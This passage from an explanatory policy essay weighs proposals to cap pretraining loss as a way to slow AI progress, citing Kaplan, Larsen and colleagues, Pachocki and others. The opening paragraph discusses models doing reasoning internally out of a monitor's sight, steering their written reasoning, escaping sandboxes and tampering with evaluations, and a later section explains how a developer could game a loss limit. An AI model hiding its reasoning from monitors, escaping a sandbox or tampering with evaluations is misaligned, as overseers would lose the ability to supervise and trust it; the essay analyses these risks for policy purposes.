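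Unlike a limit on loss, limits on finished models cover post-training. But one reason to restrict pretraining in particular is that, as Kaplan accepts, a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when asked to. Two models with equal benchmark scores could therefore differ in how easily people can supervise them, and the one with the higher loss might be safer. Kaplan replies that developers can strengthen the monitors as models grow, at least to catch specific misconduct such as escaping from a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation.

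### Cheating and unused progress

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which developers would train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think it would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing down.

Their first worry is that a developer could cheat by raising a model's measured loss without making it less capable. A highly capable model trained never to write the letter Z would have infinite measured loss, because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. Auditors would notice this at once, but a developer could cheat more subtly. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70 and the lowest loss allowed is 0.76. If the developer reduced the probability of the correct token 400-fold on one token in a hundred, the loss would rise by 0.06 and the model would comply.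 If those tokens were mostly comments and spacing in program code, the model might be just as useful as before.

Auditors could read the training code and data, or retrain the model briefly to see whether its loss drops back. Some cases would remain unclear, because a developer might have good reasons to change the tokenizer or to train a model to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one, and either change could affect the measured loss.

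The second worry is that developers would keep discovering better methods while the limit is in force, without using them. Suppose the limit lasts a year, in which efficiency triples and available training compute grows fivefold. The first run after the limit then has 15 times the effective compute of the last run before it, and under the refit exponent its reducible loss is 38 per cent lower. Rivals could also steal the unused methods, or one developer could break the agreement and pull ahead quickly.

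Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay still provides extra time, and that it does harm on balance only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Developers could also lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well, so that there would be less unused progress to release when the limit is lifted.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose another approach, which is to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. They would rather classify too much work as capabilities research than too little, because companies would have an incentive to label such research as something else. The limit could restrain reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so developers would gain less by switching from one to the other. But it would not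 measure what the resulting models can do, and a good enough idea could still produce a large gain from little compute.

### How far ability could run at a fixed loss

The disagreement over these proposals is largely about how much developers could improve models without lowering the loss further. Pachocki's view implies that these gains could be large but would eventually run out, since he thinks new kinds of ability come mainly from pretraining. The slowing gains between o1 and GPT-5.2 modestly support this, as do the ceilings researchers have found in individual reinforcement learning runs.

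Kaplan's figures imply more room for gains without lower loss. OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss, and Ivanov estimates that open models have made about half of their recent progress at a fixed loss. Neither figure shows how long such gains could last. A limit would also apply to base models much stronger than GPT-4o's, and post-training may be able to draw more ability out of them.

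Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone can already produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on loss might not limit capability at all. That researcher could not lower the pretraining loss below the limit, but it could improve reinforcement learning or invent a kind of training in which next-token loss no longer measures what matters.

Developers could also use better pretraining methods to make models smaller instead of lowering their loss. Under the refit, a threefold gain in efficiency would let the same chips run almost 1.8 times as many copies of a model with the same loss. If those copies did useful research, research capacity would grow even though each new base model had the same loss as the last.
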